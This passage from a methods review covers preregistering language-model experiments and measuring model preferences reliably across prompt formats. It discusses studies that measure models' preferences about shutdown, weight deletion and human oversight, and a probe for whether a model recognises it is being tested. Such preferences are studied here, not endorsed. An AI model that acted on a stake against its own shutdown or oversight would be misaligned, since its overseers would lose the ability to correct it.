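| Doesn't support it | Improves | The study did not confirm its main claim. Training may have promoted several birds together, which needs a new test. |
| Doesn't support it | No clear change | The study found no clear evidence of either effect. |

The third row matters most because a researcher would be tempted to switch claims in that case. In the earlier example with five animals, owl rose from fourth place to third while its margin over eagle fell.

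A difference of 0.40 multiplies the odds of owl against eagle by about 1.5. With ten runs per group, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, and the confidence interval extends about 0.28 on either side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.35 would therefore support the claim, one of 0.05 would rule out a difference of 0.40 or more, and one of 0.20 would leave both possibilities open. Without the second threshold, the researcher could call any nonsignificant result promising.

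Each trained model counts only once because testing whether the owl texts reliably have this effect requires more training runs. Extra prompts only make each model's average more precise.

### Registering larger evaluations

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) extends registration to evaluations of AI systems in general, such as tests of whether a customer-service bot treats all groups of users alike. In its protocol, a team sets its goals, designs the evaluation, writes a project plan and registers all this before running anything. The team may return to an earlier stage if a choice turns out badly, as long as it documents and justifies the change. The protocol is mainly for small and medium-sized teams that build on existing models and have no evaluation procedure of their own.

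Carro and colleagues also worry that large developers have a commercial reason to report the benchmarks on which their models do well. They note that the documents published with recent frontier models contain little about why the developer chose those benchmarks or whether it ran others. A registered plan would let outsiders compare what a developer intended to measure with what it published. Carro and colleagues base their case for registration on its record in fields such as medicine and psychology. Their six use cases illustrate how the protocol works but can't show how many false findings it would prevent.

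### Testing on the next model

A researcher studying a released model can run the experiment before registering it, and nobody would know. To prevent this, Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers develop the procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run it on the first eligible model released. The researchers can't have tuned their prompts to that model because it didn't exist when they registered the procedure.

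The eligibility rule must be precise enough for an outsider to apply to any new release. It can name model families and set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and it should cover what happens if a company launches a new family. The researchers also need a rule for dropping a model that can't do the task. Thomas and colleagues dropped models that gave invalid answers more than half the time.

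In the retrospective comparison with peer reviews and food diaries, described earlier, this design would have blocked nearly three quarters of false effects. On March 25, 2026, Thomas and colleagues also registered a test with the same two tasks, six days before the next eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out. Seven configurations had produced false effects on the previous model, and six of those effects disappeared on Grok. Seven cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is consistent with the retrospective one.

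Waiting for a newer model without registering a configuration would not have given the same protection. Grok 4.20 produced false effects in 5 of the 22 combinations of task and configuration, mostly not the same ones as its predecessor, so a researcher free to search across configurations would soon have found one. A dishonest researcher could also try to get around the design by registering the configuration with the strongest false effect on the current model, or the one that had produced false effects on the most models so far. In the retrospective data, the design blocked at least 60% of false effects under both strategies.

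A safeguard that blocks false effects might block real ones too. To check, Thomas and colleagues resampled the food diaries so that the later day had fewer calories in 55% to 95% of pairs. A measurement on the next model confirmed these effects about as often as a second measurement on the same model did. This may not hold for preferences, because unlike calories, they have no correct answer for every model to estimate.

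The wait for a new model averaged about two weeks. For studies of preferences, the larger problem is that the new model may differ from those the claim was about, so a failed test doesn't show that the original finding was false. Researchers can therefore register one test with new prompts on the current models, to check the original claim, and another on the next model, to check whether the claim generalizes. Training studies can more simply register a test on new training runs, which also produce models that didn't exist at registration.

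### Failed tests and what followed

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) registered a test of whether a language model, just before choosing between two routes, represents where the route it does not choose leads. Google's Gemma 4 31B read the rules of small artificial worlds and chose route A or B. A probe on its activations was used to identify, from six candidates, the second state along the unchosen route. The worlds came in pairs that differed in that route, and a pair counted as a success only if the probe was right in both worlds. Random guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 36 (2.8%).

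Sion's plan took the more probable of "A" and "B" as the model's decision, and separately recorded whether another token, such as "To", was the most probable in the whole vocabulary. Cases where another token was the most probable stayed in the analysis if the choice between A and B was correct. To confirm the main hypothesis, the probe had to beat four baselines, with the 95% interval for each difference entirely above zero. The result would have counted as insufficient with fewer than 180 usable pairs or fewer than 100 families of related worlds.

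On development data, the best probe scored 3.0%, while a baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's choice scored 15.6%, so failure looked likely before the final test. Sion still ran the registered test unchanged. On 293 pairs from 200 families, the probe scored 2.0% and the same baseline scored 19.5%. The probe beat only one of the four baselines, so Sion reported that the main hypothesis was not met and retired the test set.

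Sion then looked for the reason in the development data and labelled this work exploratory. The probe could not identify even states on the chosen route that the prompt named explicitly, so its failure on the unchosen route was weak evidence about the model. A better probe succeeded in 69% of pairs. However, each world had only two states at the relevant step, one per route, and a control that identified the chosen state and picked the other succeeded in 82%. A high score on the registered measure would therefore not have shown that the model represented the unchosen route. Sion had already written a protocol for a new confirmatory test with the better probe, but suspended it.

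Sion then redesigned the worlds so that elimination couldn't give the answer. Before collecting the new data, Sion simulated probes with no relevant information and found that they could pass the planned significance test every time if their two guesses within a pair tended to be opposites. Sion replaced the test and dated the amendment. The first probe in the new worlds failed a check on known information, so Sion added data and used only that check to choose a different layer. The new probe passed, but it identified the unchosen continuation in only 52.1% of worlds, where chance is 50% (p = 0.18). Sion stopped there. Another test with 600 families would have had only a 35% chance of detecting a true advantage of about two percentage points.

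A failed prediction can also suggest its opposite. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (Gan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that a skill learned in one output format can barely show up in others. The researchers used gradients, the directions in which the training data would push the model's weights, to try to predict which combinations of task and format would have this problem. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the prediction did worse than chance (AUC 0.21), which suggested that the relationship ran the other way.

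Gan and colleagues revised the hypothesis and registered a test on 18 combinations from a larger model that they had not used in the revision. The AUC was 0.486, about what guessing would give. If they had stopped at the first model, they could have published the reversed pattern as a discovery. In another registered test, they removed a format-related component from the training updates and required accuracy in other formats to rise by at least 5 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 0.25 points in one case and 1.05 in the other, and they reported a failure without lowering the threshold.

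### A threshold set too early

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) set out to test whether one language model could judge from a partial solution to an arithmetic problem whether the final answer would be right. They registered thresholds for how consistent the judge's results had to be before they would test this hypothesis, and they never reached that test.

In the first campaign, the judge twice estimated the chance that each of four candidate solutions was correct. The median Spearman correlation between the two rankings had to be at least 0.90, but it was 0.40. In the second campaign, a judge ranked ten candidates, and the researchers sent 100 identical requests again the next day. At least 99 had to return exactly the same ranking, but only 78 did.

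Other readouts would have made the second result look much better. The top candidate stayed the same in 95 of the 100 repeats, and 98.6% of candidate pairs kept their order. Zhu and Zhang had decided in advance not to change the measure, so they reported both campaigns as failures. They also disclose that they settled part of the second plan only after seeing two development results.

The first threshold proved unattainable. The judge's estimates changed by a median of only 0.007 between repeats, but the two closest candidates in a group typically differed by just 0.0000000003, so tiny fluctuations reordered them. In 84% of tasks, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, so there was no right solution to rank above a wrong one. The judge also never met the threshold in 500 simulated attempts that replaced each estimate with the average of up to 500 yes-or-no answers, for a total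 of 748,000 requests.

Zhu and Zhang had chosen the thresholds without measuring these quantities. They now recommend running a pilot, simulating the decision rule, and fixing a threshold only if a good instrument would pass at least 90% of the time and a bad one at most 10%. Their study made nearly 53,000 requests, and they estimate that a pilot of about a thousand would have exposed both problems.

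The researchers registered their follow-up experiments separately and didn't pool the new data with the old. One experiment tested whether the service had changed overnight. Exact agreement was 80.5% between repeats on the same day and 80.0% between different days, so the delay didn't cause the disagreement. Four providers had similar problems, with median same-day agreement between 74% and 88%. A model on a server the researchers controlled reached 93% when the server was otherwise idle and 83% under load. Recording the version of a hosted model is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee the same answers when the questions are repeated.

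A full-list rank has the same weakness as these rankings, because two animals with nearly equal probabilities can swap places after a change that barely moves a margin. Anyone who wants to register a rank should first measure how often it changes when nothing else has changed.

### Objections and replies

These cases support the objection that registration can commit researchers to a bad measure. Vaccaro accepts that researchers may have to report an analysis they now think is poor, but would let them depart from the plan if they disclose and justify the change. A pilot also helps, though it reveals only the flaws that researchers think to look for. Sion's early checks showed that the original target was always the state with the lowest reward printed in the prompt, and Sion replaced it, but the checks did not reveal the problem of elimination. When a registered measure proves bad, the best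 course is to report its result, explain the flaw, and register a better measure for new data, as Zhu and Zhang did with their follow-ups.

Another objection is that outsiders can't verify a private record. The dates on Gan and colleagues' plans come from the headers of their own documents, and Sion says that the seal on the test data was procedural and would not have stopped an administrator. An independent registry makes the dates verifiable, but someone could still register twenty versions and cite the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues point out, however, that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates and that OSF makes registrations public after a waiting period.

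Even an accurate registration date doesn't prove that nobody queried the model beforehand. Vaccaro's template includes a signed statement that data collection hasn't begun, and she argues that a public record makes lying riskier, especially if researchers also share raw outputs. Testing on the next model to be released gives stronger protection. An easier option is to have someone outside the team write the test prompts after the registration.

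Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubt that registration is worth it when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that the low cost makes it easy to search for a good result. She compares such experiments to meta-analyses, which researchers now commonly register even though they also cost almost nothing to redo. Horton and colleagues could answer that low cost also makes it easy for others to repeat the experiments with new prompts. That would be a good safeguard if people did it routinely, but Vaccaro doubts that busy reviewers will.

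Good readouts come from exploration, which limits when registration is useful. Sion's most useful finding, that elimination could explain a high score, came from unregistered work. Registration allows such work as long as researchers keep it separate from the confirmatory test. When nobody yet knows which readout works for a question, a study that openly compares several is more useful than a registered test of one chosen arbitrarily.

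Any single choice of prompt and format is somewhat arbitrary, even after a good pilot. Vaccaro's solution is to register a set of models, prompts and settings, along with a rule for combining the results, and to report all the results.

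## Testing whether a result survives a change of format

A researcher who registers several formats, as Vaccaro recommends, will usually get different results from them. Measuring how much of the difference comes from the formats requires a crossed design, in which every model answers about every outcome in every format. If one team asks GPT about owls with a forced choice and another asks Claude about dogs with a rating, nobody can tell whether their results differ because of the model, the animal or the format.

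In research on what models want for themselves, Mazeika and colleagues reported coherent preferences, while Mikaelson and colleagues mostly didn't find them. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47 when the deployment context changed. These studies used different models, outcomes and instruments, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the instrument. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the instrument.

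### Dividing up the variance

Suppose two models each give owls a score from 0 to 10 in two formats. The table shows three fictional sets of results.

| | Model A, choice | Model A, rating | Model B, choice | Model B, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the models differ | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Only the formats differ | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| The effect of the format depends on the model | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

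When only the models differ, model A scores owls higher in both formats, and the two models score owls equally within each format when only the formats differ. The bottom row shows what statisticians call an interaction, where model A scores owls higher in the choice format and model B scores them higher in the rating format. A claim about which model likes owls more would then hold for only one format.

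Real results mix these patterns with random noise. Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, is a way to estimate how much variance each source contributes. Researchers treat the instruments in a study as a sample of all those they could have used, and calculate how well the results would hold up with a new sample. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) applies the standard procedure to automated essay scoring. Researchers write equations for how much each source of variance should contribute to the differences between averages, then solve for the variances that match the data. If a source contributes little, its estimate can be negative, and researchers then set it to zero.

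Generalisability theory has two measures of reliability. The generalisability coefficient, which Hung uses, concerns relative standing, such as which model scores higher, while the index of dependability also concerns the level of the scores. If a rating format lowers every model's score by two points, only the index of dependability falls.

### Fifteen outcomes through five instruments

Hung's 15 outcomes included shutdown, deletion of the model's weights, memory across conversations, human oversight, repetitive work and the ability to leave a distressing conversation. Hung tested eight models on all of them, using five instruments with five repeats.

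| Instrument | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Chooses between two described states of the world | Utility fitted to the choices |
| Self-prediction | Predicts which of two states it is about to choose | Utility fitted to the predictions |
| Numerical ramp | Collects points, at a cost that rises along a numbered scale | Level at which it stops |
| Verbal ramp | Does the same with the cost described in words | Level at which it stops |
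| Exchange rate | States how much of one outcome is worth another | Logarithm of the rate |

Hung combined 11,400 scored elicitations into 3,000 scores, one for each model, instrument, outcome and repeat. However, 158 scores were missing and the method needs a complete set, so Hung dropped Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3. That left GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

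Because the five scores have different units, Hung also standardized them within each combination of model and instrument. This keeps the differences between outcomes but removes any difference between models in the overall strength of their preferences.

### From variance to reliability

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome (ranking common to all models and instruments) | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
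| Model × outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Instrument × outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model × instrument × outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Noise between repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

Two of these components describe how the models' rankings differ from one another. The model × outcome component is the part that stays the same when the instrument changes, and the three-way component is the part that doesn't. Hung's main result is the share that depends on the instrument:

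0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876

Imprecise scoring alone would produce some apparent dependence on the instrument. To estimate how much, Hung simulated 200 studies in which all five instruments measured the same preferences. The share averaged 0.278 and never exceeded 0.442. In the real data, the share stayed between 0.777 and 0.934 when Hung left out any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that didn't suit the verbal ramp.

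The same components give the generalisability coefficient for five instruments with five repeats each:

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

Averaging over five instruments divides the instrument-dependent part by five. It divides the noise by 25, because there are 25 scores for each model and outcome. With one instrument and one repeat, nothing shrinks:

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279) = 0.051

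Extra repeats reduce only the noise, so even unlimited repeats of one instrument would give a coefficient of 0.124. With 25 scores per outcome, the coefficient is 0.12 if all the scores come from one instrument, 0.35 if five come from each of five instruments, and 0.57 if each comes from a different instrument. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments with five repeats each. *GYROval* cites a similar calculation by Žatuchin, in which going from 1 repeat to 20 raised the coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

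### What the models have in common

Hung is too pessimistic about many studies in concluding that a study with a single instrument reproduces about a twentieth of the variance in the preferences it reports. The formula counts only differences between models as signal, and the five models differed little in how they ranked the outcomes, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95.

A researcher who wants to know which outcomes one model ranks highest can also count the ranking that all the models share as signal. The signal is then 0.1883 + 0.0279, or 0.2162, and the instrument-dependent part is 0.3124 + 0.1963, or 0.5087. The coefficient becomes 0.65 for Hung's design and 0.21 for one instrument with one repeat, and about 11 instruments would reach 0.80. The instrument-dependent part is still 70% of the sum of the two, so Hung's warning about single instruments holds in a weaker form.

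Instruments agreed when their formats were similar. Averaged over all eight models, the outcome scores from forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and those from the two ramps correlated at 0.86. Forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one. A researcher who confirmed a forced-choice result by self-prediction would have learned almost nothing about whether it survives a change of format. The estimate of 38 instruments also assumes that new instruments would be as varied as these five, and near-copies would help less.

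Hung also calculated a coefficient for each outcome separately. Human oversight had the highest, at 0.894, followed by criticism at 0.769 and the properties of a successor model at 0.746. Only human oversight passed 0.80, the level conventionally required for decisions about individual cases. The instruments therefore largely agreed on which models accept oversight more readily, but this doesn't show that every model wants it. Luck may also have raised the 0.894 figure, since it is the highest of 15 estimates, each from only five models.

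The coefficient was zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation, and memory across conversations. A coefficient can be low because the instruments give different comparisons of the models, as with weight deletion, which had the largest interaction between model and instrument of any outcome (0.683). It can also be low because the models hardly differ. This was the main reason for the low coefficient (0.255) for running as parallel instances, where the interaction was only 0.029. If every model valued an outcome equally and every instrument showed this, the coefficient would be zero.

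### Refusals and missing models

How often models gave a usable answer also depended on the instrument. They did so 92.3% of the time with the verbal ramp and 71.9% of the time with the exchange-rate question, which they refused to answer 8.6% of the time. Across all instruments, GPT-5.6 Sol always gave a usable answer, while Claude gave one 63.3% of the time and refused 18.4% of the time. Hermes gave one only 37.1% of the time, partly because it often reached the length limit.

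The balanced analysis therefore describes five models that answer readily, and its results may not apply to the others. It also lacks a planned comparison between Llama and Hermes, which share a base model but had different later training. Their preferences had a correlation of only 0.05, but Hermes's answers were too noisy for this to show that later training determines preferences.

Some usable answers contained little information. Every scored exchange-rate answer from Claude was zero, so they ranked no outcome above another. Gemini answered zero 96% of the time but stayed in the analysis. Standardizing made its scores vary as much as any other set, even though few of them differed from zero, which probably made the instruments seem to disagree more than they did. This can't explain the main result, though, because the instrument-dependent share stayed above 0.8 whichever instrument Hung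 left out.

### How far to trust the result

Hung worked alone during a research sprint. Each instrument had only one wording, so some of the disagreement may come from wording instead of format. Hung recorded the hypotheses and analysis rules before the main run, but in the project's own repository rather than a public registry.

One of those hypotheses was that all the instruments would correlate positively. Two correlations were negative, and both involved the verbal ramp, for which Hung had to write the wording for favourable outcomes. Hung accepts that the verbal ramp's scores may run in the wrong direction. A complete reversal seems unlikely, because correcting it would turn the ramp's correlation of 0.86 with the numerical ramp into −0.86, but the scores for some outcomes could still be reversed. Neither kind of reversal would explain the lack of agreement between forced choice and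 the numerical ramp.

A more serious possibility is that the instruments measure different things. When a model stops collecting points depends on how much it values points as well as how much it dislikes what it must accept to get them, whereas a forced choice between shutdown and repetitive work involves no points. Height and weight also rank people differently, without either measurement being wrong. Generalisability theory assumes that the instruments are interchangeable measures of one quantity, and its formulas can't test that assumption. Whichever explanation is right, a ranking from one type of instrument poorly predicts the ranking from another.

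Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found a similar problem with internal readouts. Researchers have tried to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested by using a probe, built by comparing the model's activations on prompts that announce a test with those on prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and tried all 36 combinations on four sizes of Qwen2.5, keeping the tasks the same. Depending on the wording, the correlation between the probe's score and model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94. Two published studies had reported opposite trends, and both results fell within this range.

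Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in Noël's scores. With one pair of wordings, the generalisability coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. As in Hung's study, the models differed little, with the four average scores spanning only 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 0.5. Noël also deliberately chose varied wordings, so another set might produce less disagreement.

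### When people reverse their preferences

People's preferences can also depend on the response format. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose a bet from each pair and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

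After choosing the safer bet, students put a higher price on the riskier one 83% of the time, but after choosing the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one only 6% of the time. Carelessness would have produced more reversals in the second direction. Indifference doesn't explain the result either, because students rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them.

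In another experiment, 14 students played for real money. They made each choice three times and were reminded of their earlier answers before the third. The two reversal rates were 56% and 11%. A third group of students named the highest price they would pay for a bet instead of the lowest price at which they would sell it. Their rates were 51% and 27%, so the type of price also made a difference. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino too, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

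Lichtenstein and Slovic explain this by saying that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, while a choice has no such starting point, so the size of the prize matters more for prices than for choices. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012; first published in 1988) treats this as part of a wider pattern in which the weight people give to a feature depends on the kind of answer they are asked for.

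Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran a similar test on six language models. They described a user's preferences and asked each model how much the user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model answers that the user would pay at most $400 for flight A, which costs $300, and $480 for flight B, which costs $350. Flight B is the better deal by $30. If the researcher asks what change in B's price would make the two offers equally good, the model should answer that the price would have to rise by $30. An answer of "$20 cheaper" would instead imply that A is the better deal.

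Each model faced 48 such comparisons, with 15 repeats of every question. Depending on the model, the two methods differed by more than noise would explain in 42% to 88% of comparisons, and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 13%. The lower rate of reversals doesn't show that models are more consistent than people, because Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their bets to produce reversals. The models were also predicting a user's preferences, and Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions.

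### Evidence of consistency

Other studies have found that models answer consistently across formats. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, tested models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 with 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They compared answers across paraphrases, related questions, four languages, and multiple-choice and free-text formats. Their inconsistency measure is 0 when the answers are identical and about 0.46 when a model switches completely between supporting and opposing something.

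The larger models were relatively consistent in all these comparisons. Across related questions on a topic, the average inconsistency was 0.19 for Llama 3 and 0.29 for 84 people who answered questions on controversial US topics. Inconsistency varied widely by topic. Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. Models were generally somewhat less consistent in free text than in multiple choice.

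These results contradict Hung's less directly than they may seem to. If every model supports women's rights in every format, Moore and colleagues count this as perfect consistency, while Hung's coefficient would be zero because the models don't differ. Moore and colleagues also compared formats that were more alike. They asked the same question in multiple-choice and free-text form, then had Llama 3 sort the free-text answers by whether they supported or opposed the topic. This sorting hides any change in how strongly a model supports something, which Hung's ramps and exchange rates could reveal.

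Later studies fit this explanation. *GYROval* put two-option questions about cultural values to 20 models. The models' ranking stayed similar across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even though their scores could shift by more than 20% of the scale. That stability was measured within one format, whereas the STONIC study found almost no agreement between a questionnaire and free text. Rozen and colleagues (2025), cited in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), also found that whether a model's values look coherent depends strongly on how researchers elicit them.

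### Constructed preferences or poor measurements

There are two main ways to interpret a preference that changes with the format. One is that the question constructs the preference, so the model or person has no ranking of the options until asked, and the form of the question determines which features count. The other is that a stable preference exists, but each instrument measures it with its own error. Work by Chawla and colleagues suggests a third possibility, that a model has several rankings and uses different ones on different occasions.

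Whether averaging over formats helps depends on why the results differ between them. If formats only add error, averaging over many varied ones brings the result closer to the true preference. If questions construct preferences, the average mainly reflects which formats the researcher included, and it could be very reliable but still fail to predict what the model will choose in any particular situation.

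Research on people has not settled the matter. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) describes experiments in which people put higher cash values on riskier bets, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's students did. When people instead valued the bets by naming an equally attractive probability of winning, they put higher values on the safer ones. These valuations matched their choices, which removed the overall reversal. The same happened with delayed payments when people valued them in time instead of money.

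This could mean that people have a stable preference for the safer bets and that cash prices distort it. But naming a probability may draw attention to the chance of winning, just as naming a price draws attention to the prize. The probabilities and the choices could then agree because people give the chance of winning a lot of weight in both formats. Agreement between two formats is stronger evidence of a stable preference when the formats are unlikely to share a bias.

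Whether a result survives a change of format may also depend on the preference being measured. In Hung's study, the instruments gave consistent results on how models differ about human oversight, but not about weight deletion. Beliefs about facts may be more stable than either, since Smolin and Wilder could predict capable models' answers across many kinds of prompt from a single number per case.

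A better test is whether preferences measured in several formats predict behaviour in a situation unlike any of them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) runs this kind of test with 15 choice instruments and a set of strategic games. It combines the answers from all the instruments into one estimate of a model's preferences, allowing for random lapses, and compares that estimate with the preferences implied by the model's moves in the games. If the questions create the preferences they appear to measure, the two should often disagree. They could also disagree because the formula for the preferences leaves out something that affects the model's choices, so a match would be more informative than a mismatch.

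## Interpreting and reporting readouts that disagree

Researchers who record several readouts often find that some changed and others didn't. Usually more than one explanation fits, and the explanations support different conclusions, so researchers need a check whose result depends on which explanation is right. The table lists six common patterns.

| Pattern | Possible causes | Checks that separate them |
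|---|---|---|
| The margin moves but written answers don't | The shift is too small for the sample; it affects a spelling the model doesn't write; the model declines, or reasons its way to another answer | Calculate how many replies would reveal the shift; compute the margin for each spelling; count refusals; compare answers with and without reasoning |
| The target's probability rises, but so does its rival's | Training favoured the whole category; the model answers directly more often; both words became likelier everywhere | Score the other candidates; score both words after unrelated prompts; compare with a control model |
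| The rank changes while the probability stays negligible | Noise reordered near-ties; there was real movement among answers the model almost never gives | Repeat the measurement with nothing changed; report the probability next to the rank |
| The result reverses with option order | The model has no preference and position breaks the tie; position outweighs a real preference; the model always gives the same reply, such as "yes" | Add pairs with an obvious winner; change order and labels separately; negate the question |
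| A probe succeeds where answers fail | The cutoff between the answers is in the wrong place; the model doesn't use the information; the probe detects the wording of the input | Check whether the margin ranks the cases correctly; replace the activations; run the probe on inputs without the key information |
| A forced-choice preference vanishes when the model may abstain | The model has no preference; it has a weak one; it abstains out of habit | Offer the same option on questions with an obvious answer |

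### What the checks have found

Noise can hide a change in written answers. In three of Kim and Choi's experiments with animal-loving judges, the margin shifted but the answers showed no clear change. The answer measurements were 3.7 to 8.9 times as noisy as the margin, enough to hide a shift of the size they observed. They also rescored all twelve animals in the study to check for a general drift, and found none.

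The margin may depend on the answer words. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) added unrelated text to questions about images. This moved the model's margin towards "No" when the answers were "Yes" and "No", but towards "True" when they were "True" and "False". A researcher who used only one pair would have misjudged the direction of the general effect.

Relative changes in the probability of an unlikely answer can still interest researchers, even if users would rarely see that answer. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) measured moral judgements by the margin between approving and disapproving words. In 59% of its examples, "Acceptable" had a probability below 0.1, too low for changes in the probability itself to show much. In those cases, the margin is more useful for studying the model's internal workings than for predicting its verdicts.

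A model that gives the same reply to every question can appear to be influenced by the order of the options. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) showed models pairs of sentences, one of which expressed a stereotype, and repeated each question with the sentences swapped. Qwen3.5-9B seemed to reverse its preference after the swap, but in the logs it had answered "yes" to nearly every question. Negating the question can reveal this kind of fixed reply. The small model that always answered YES in Villuri and colleagues' logic task still rarely answered NO when they negated the question.

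When position affects a model's choice, it may only be deciding between options that the model values about equally. Buchanan and Foster found that position mostly affected choices between portfolios that the model valued almost equally. A correction for position also has to be estimated in the same format as the answers it corrects, because the direction of the bias can change with the format. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5 mini leaned towards the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view in open text, but towards the last option by 23.3 points in a yes-or-no format and 12.9 points in a forced choice.

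An overall rate can hide the effect of option order on individual questions. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) asked its models questions about social bias with the options in three orders. Using one order instead of all three changed the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 points, but for 7.8% of the questions, whether a model answered or abstained depended on the order.

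The most informative check on a probe is to replace the activations it reads and see whether the model's answer changes. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B complete sentences such as "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model needs the country to answer but never writes it. At the last token of the prompt, a probe identified the country with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00 from layer 12 onwards. But when Merin replaced all the activations at that token, in layers up to 20, with those from a prompt about another country, the answer didn't change. The same replacement at the city's name changed the answer in 82% to 84% of cases. The country was therefore readable at both tokens, but the model used it only at the city's name.

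A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent. Merin compared prompts that differed only in a digit copied from a maths question, and showed that the digit was present in the activations at the end of the prompt. An ordinary probe identified the digit only 12% to 27% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Models often show the same preferences when they are allowed to abstain. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information from different types of sources. When the models could also answer "Can't be answered", 11 of them still ranked the sources as they had in a forced choice. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), letting models skip the question rarely changed measured social biases by more than 5 points.

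However, some models abstain so rarely that a preference which persists when they can abstain is only weak evidence of a real one. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models selection problems with the option "none of the above". No model chose it when a valid answer existed, but when none did, they chose it only 3% to 61% of the time. If a model that rarely abstains stops expressing a preference once it can abstain, the preference was probably weak or absent. For the models in *Mind the Gap* that gave neutral answers almost every time, the same result could just reflect a habit of answering neutrally.

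Sometimes the checks leave the disagreement unexplained. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked models to choose among several candidates and name one they had ruled out, then added an irrelevant sentence to one candidate's profile and asked again. With six candidates, 36 written choices switched to the edited candidate only when the sentence was in the rejected candidate's profile, and 9 only when it was in the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. But the probability of the edited candidate's letter rose less for the rejected candidate than for the unmentioned one. Rastogi tested three explanations, including that a few large changes dominated the average probability, and found no support for any of them. The paper reports both readouts and leaves the question open, which is better than choosing whichever readout suits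 the hypothesis.

### One study from registration to report

Suppose a researcher trains a model on texts claiming that the owl is the most intelligent bird, then asks "Which bird is the most intelligent?" The researcher registers owl's two-candidate share against eagle as the primary measure. The secondary measures are owl's rank among 100 birds and the number of written replies, out of 200, that name the owl. The study trains ten copies of the model on the owl texts and ten on gardening texts. These are the fictional results for the owl group:

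| Measure | Status | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl's share against eagle | Primary | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Owl's rank among 100 birds | Secondary | 40 | 40 |
| Written replies that name the owl | Secondary | 3 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| Probability of "owl" | Check | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| Probability of "eagle" | Check | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The share stayed at 0.50 in the gardening group, and the 95% interval for the difference between the groups is 0.07 to 0.17, so the registered prediction was correct. The last two rows show that slightly more than half of the change in the odds came from owl's gain and the rest from eagle's loss.

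The written replies are consistent with these probabilities. If the model writes "owl" as often as its probability suggests, 200 replies should contain about 2 owls before training and 2.6 after. Detecting a rise that small would take roughly 20,000 replies at each stage. With 200, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.6 percentage points to a rise of 3.7, if the replies are independent. The study was too small to tell whether the written answers changed, so the researcher can't claim that they stayed the same.

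The data support this sentence: "Training on the owl texts raised the probability of 'owl' relative to 'eagle' (its share rose from 0.50 to 0.62), but 'owl' remained 40th of 100 birds, and we found no clear change in written answers (3 of 200 before training, 4 of 200 after)."

"After training, the model chooses the owl 62% of the time" overstates the result, because the 62% is the owl's share of the 2.1% total probability that the model assigns to the two birds. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) describes the same kind of readout as "a relative preference between the two fixed candidates".

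"Training made the model believe that owls are the most intelligent birds" is an even stronger claim. But the model assigns a higher probability to 39 other birds, and only 4 of the 200 written replies named the owl. The study also didn't test whether the model defends the claim or uses it in other tasks.

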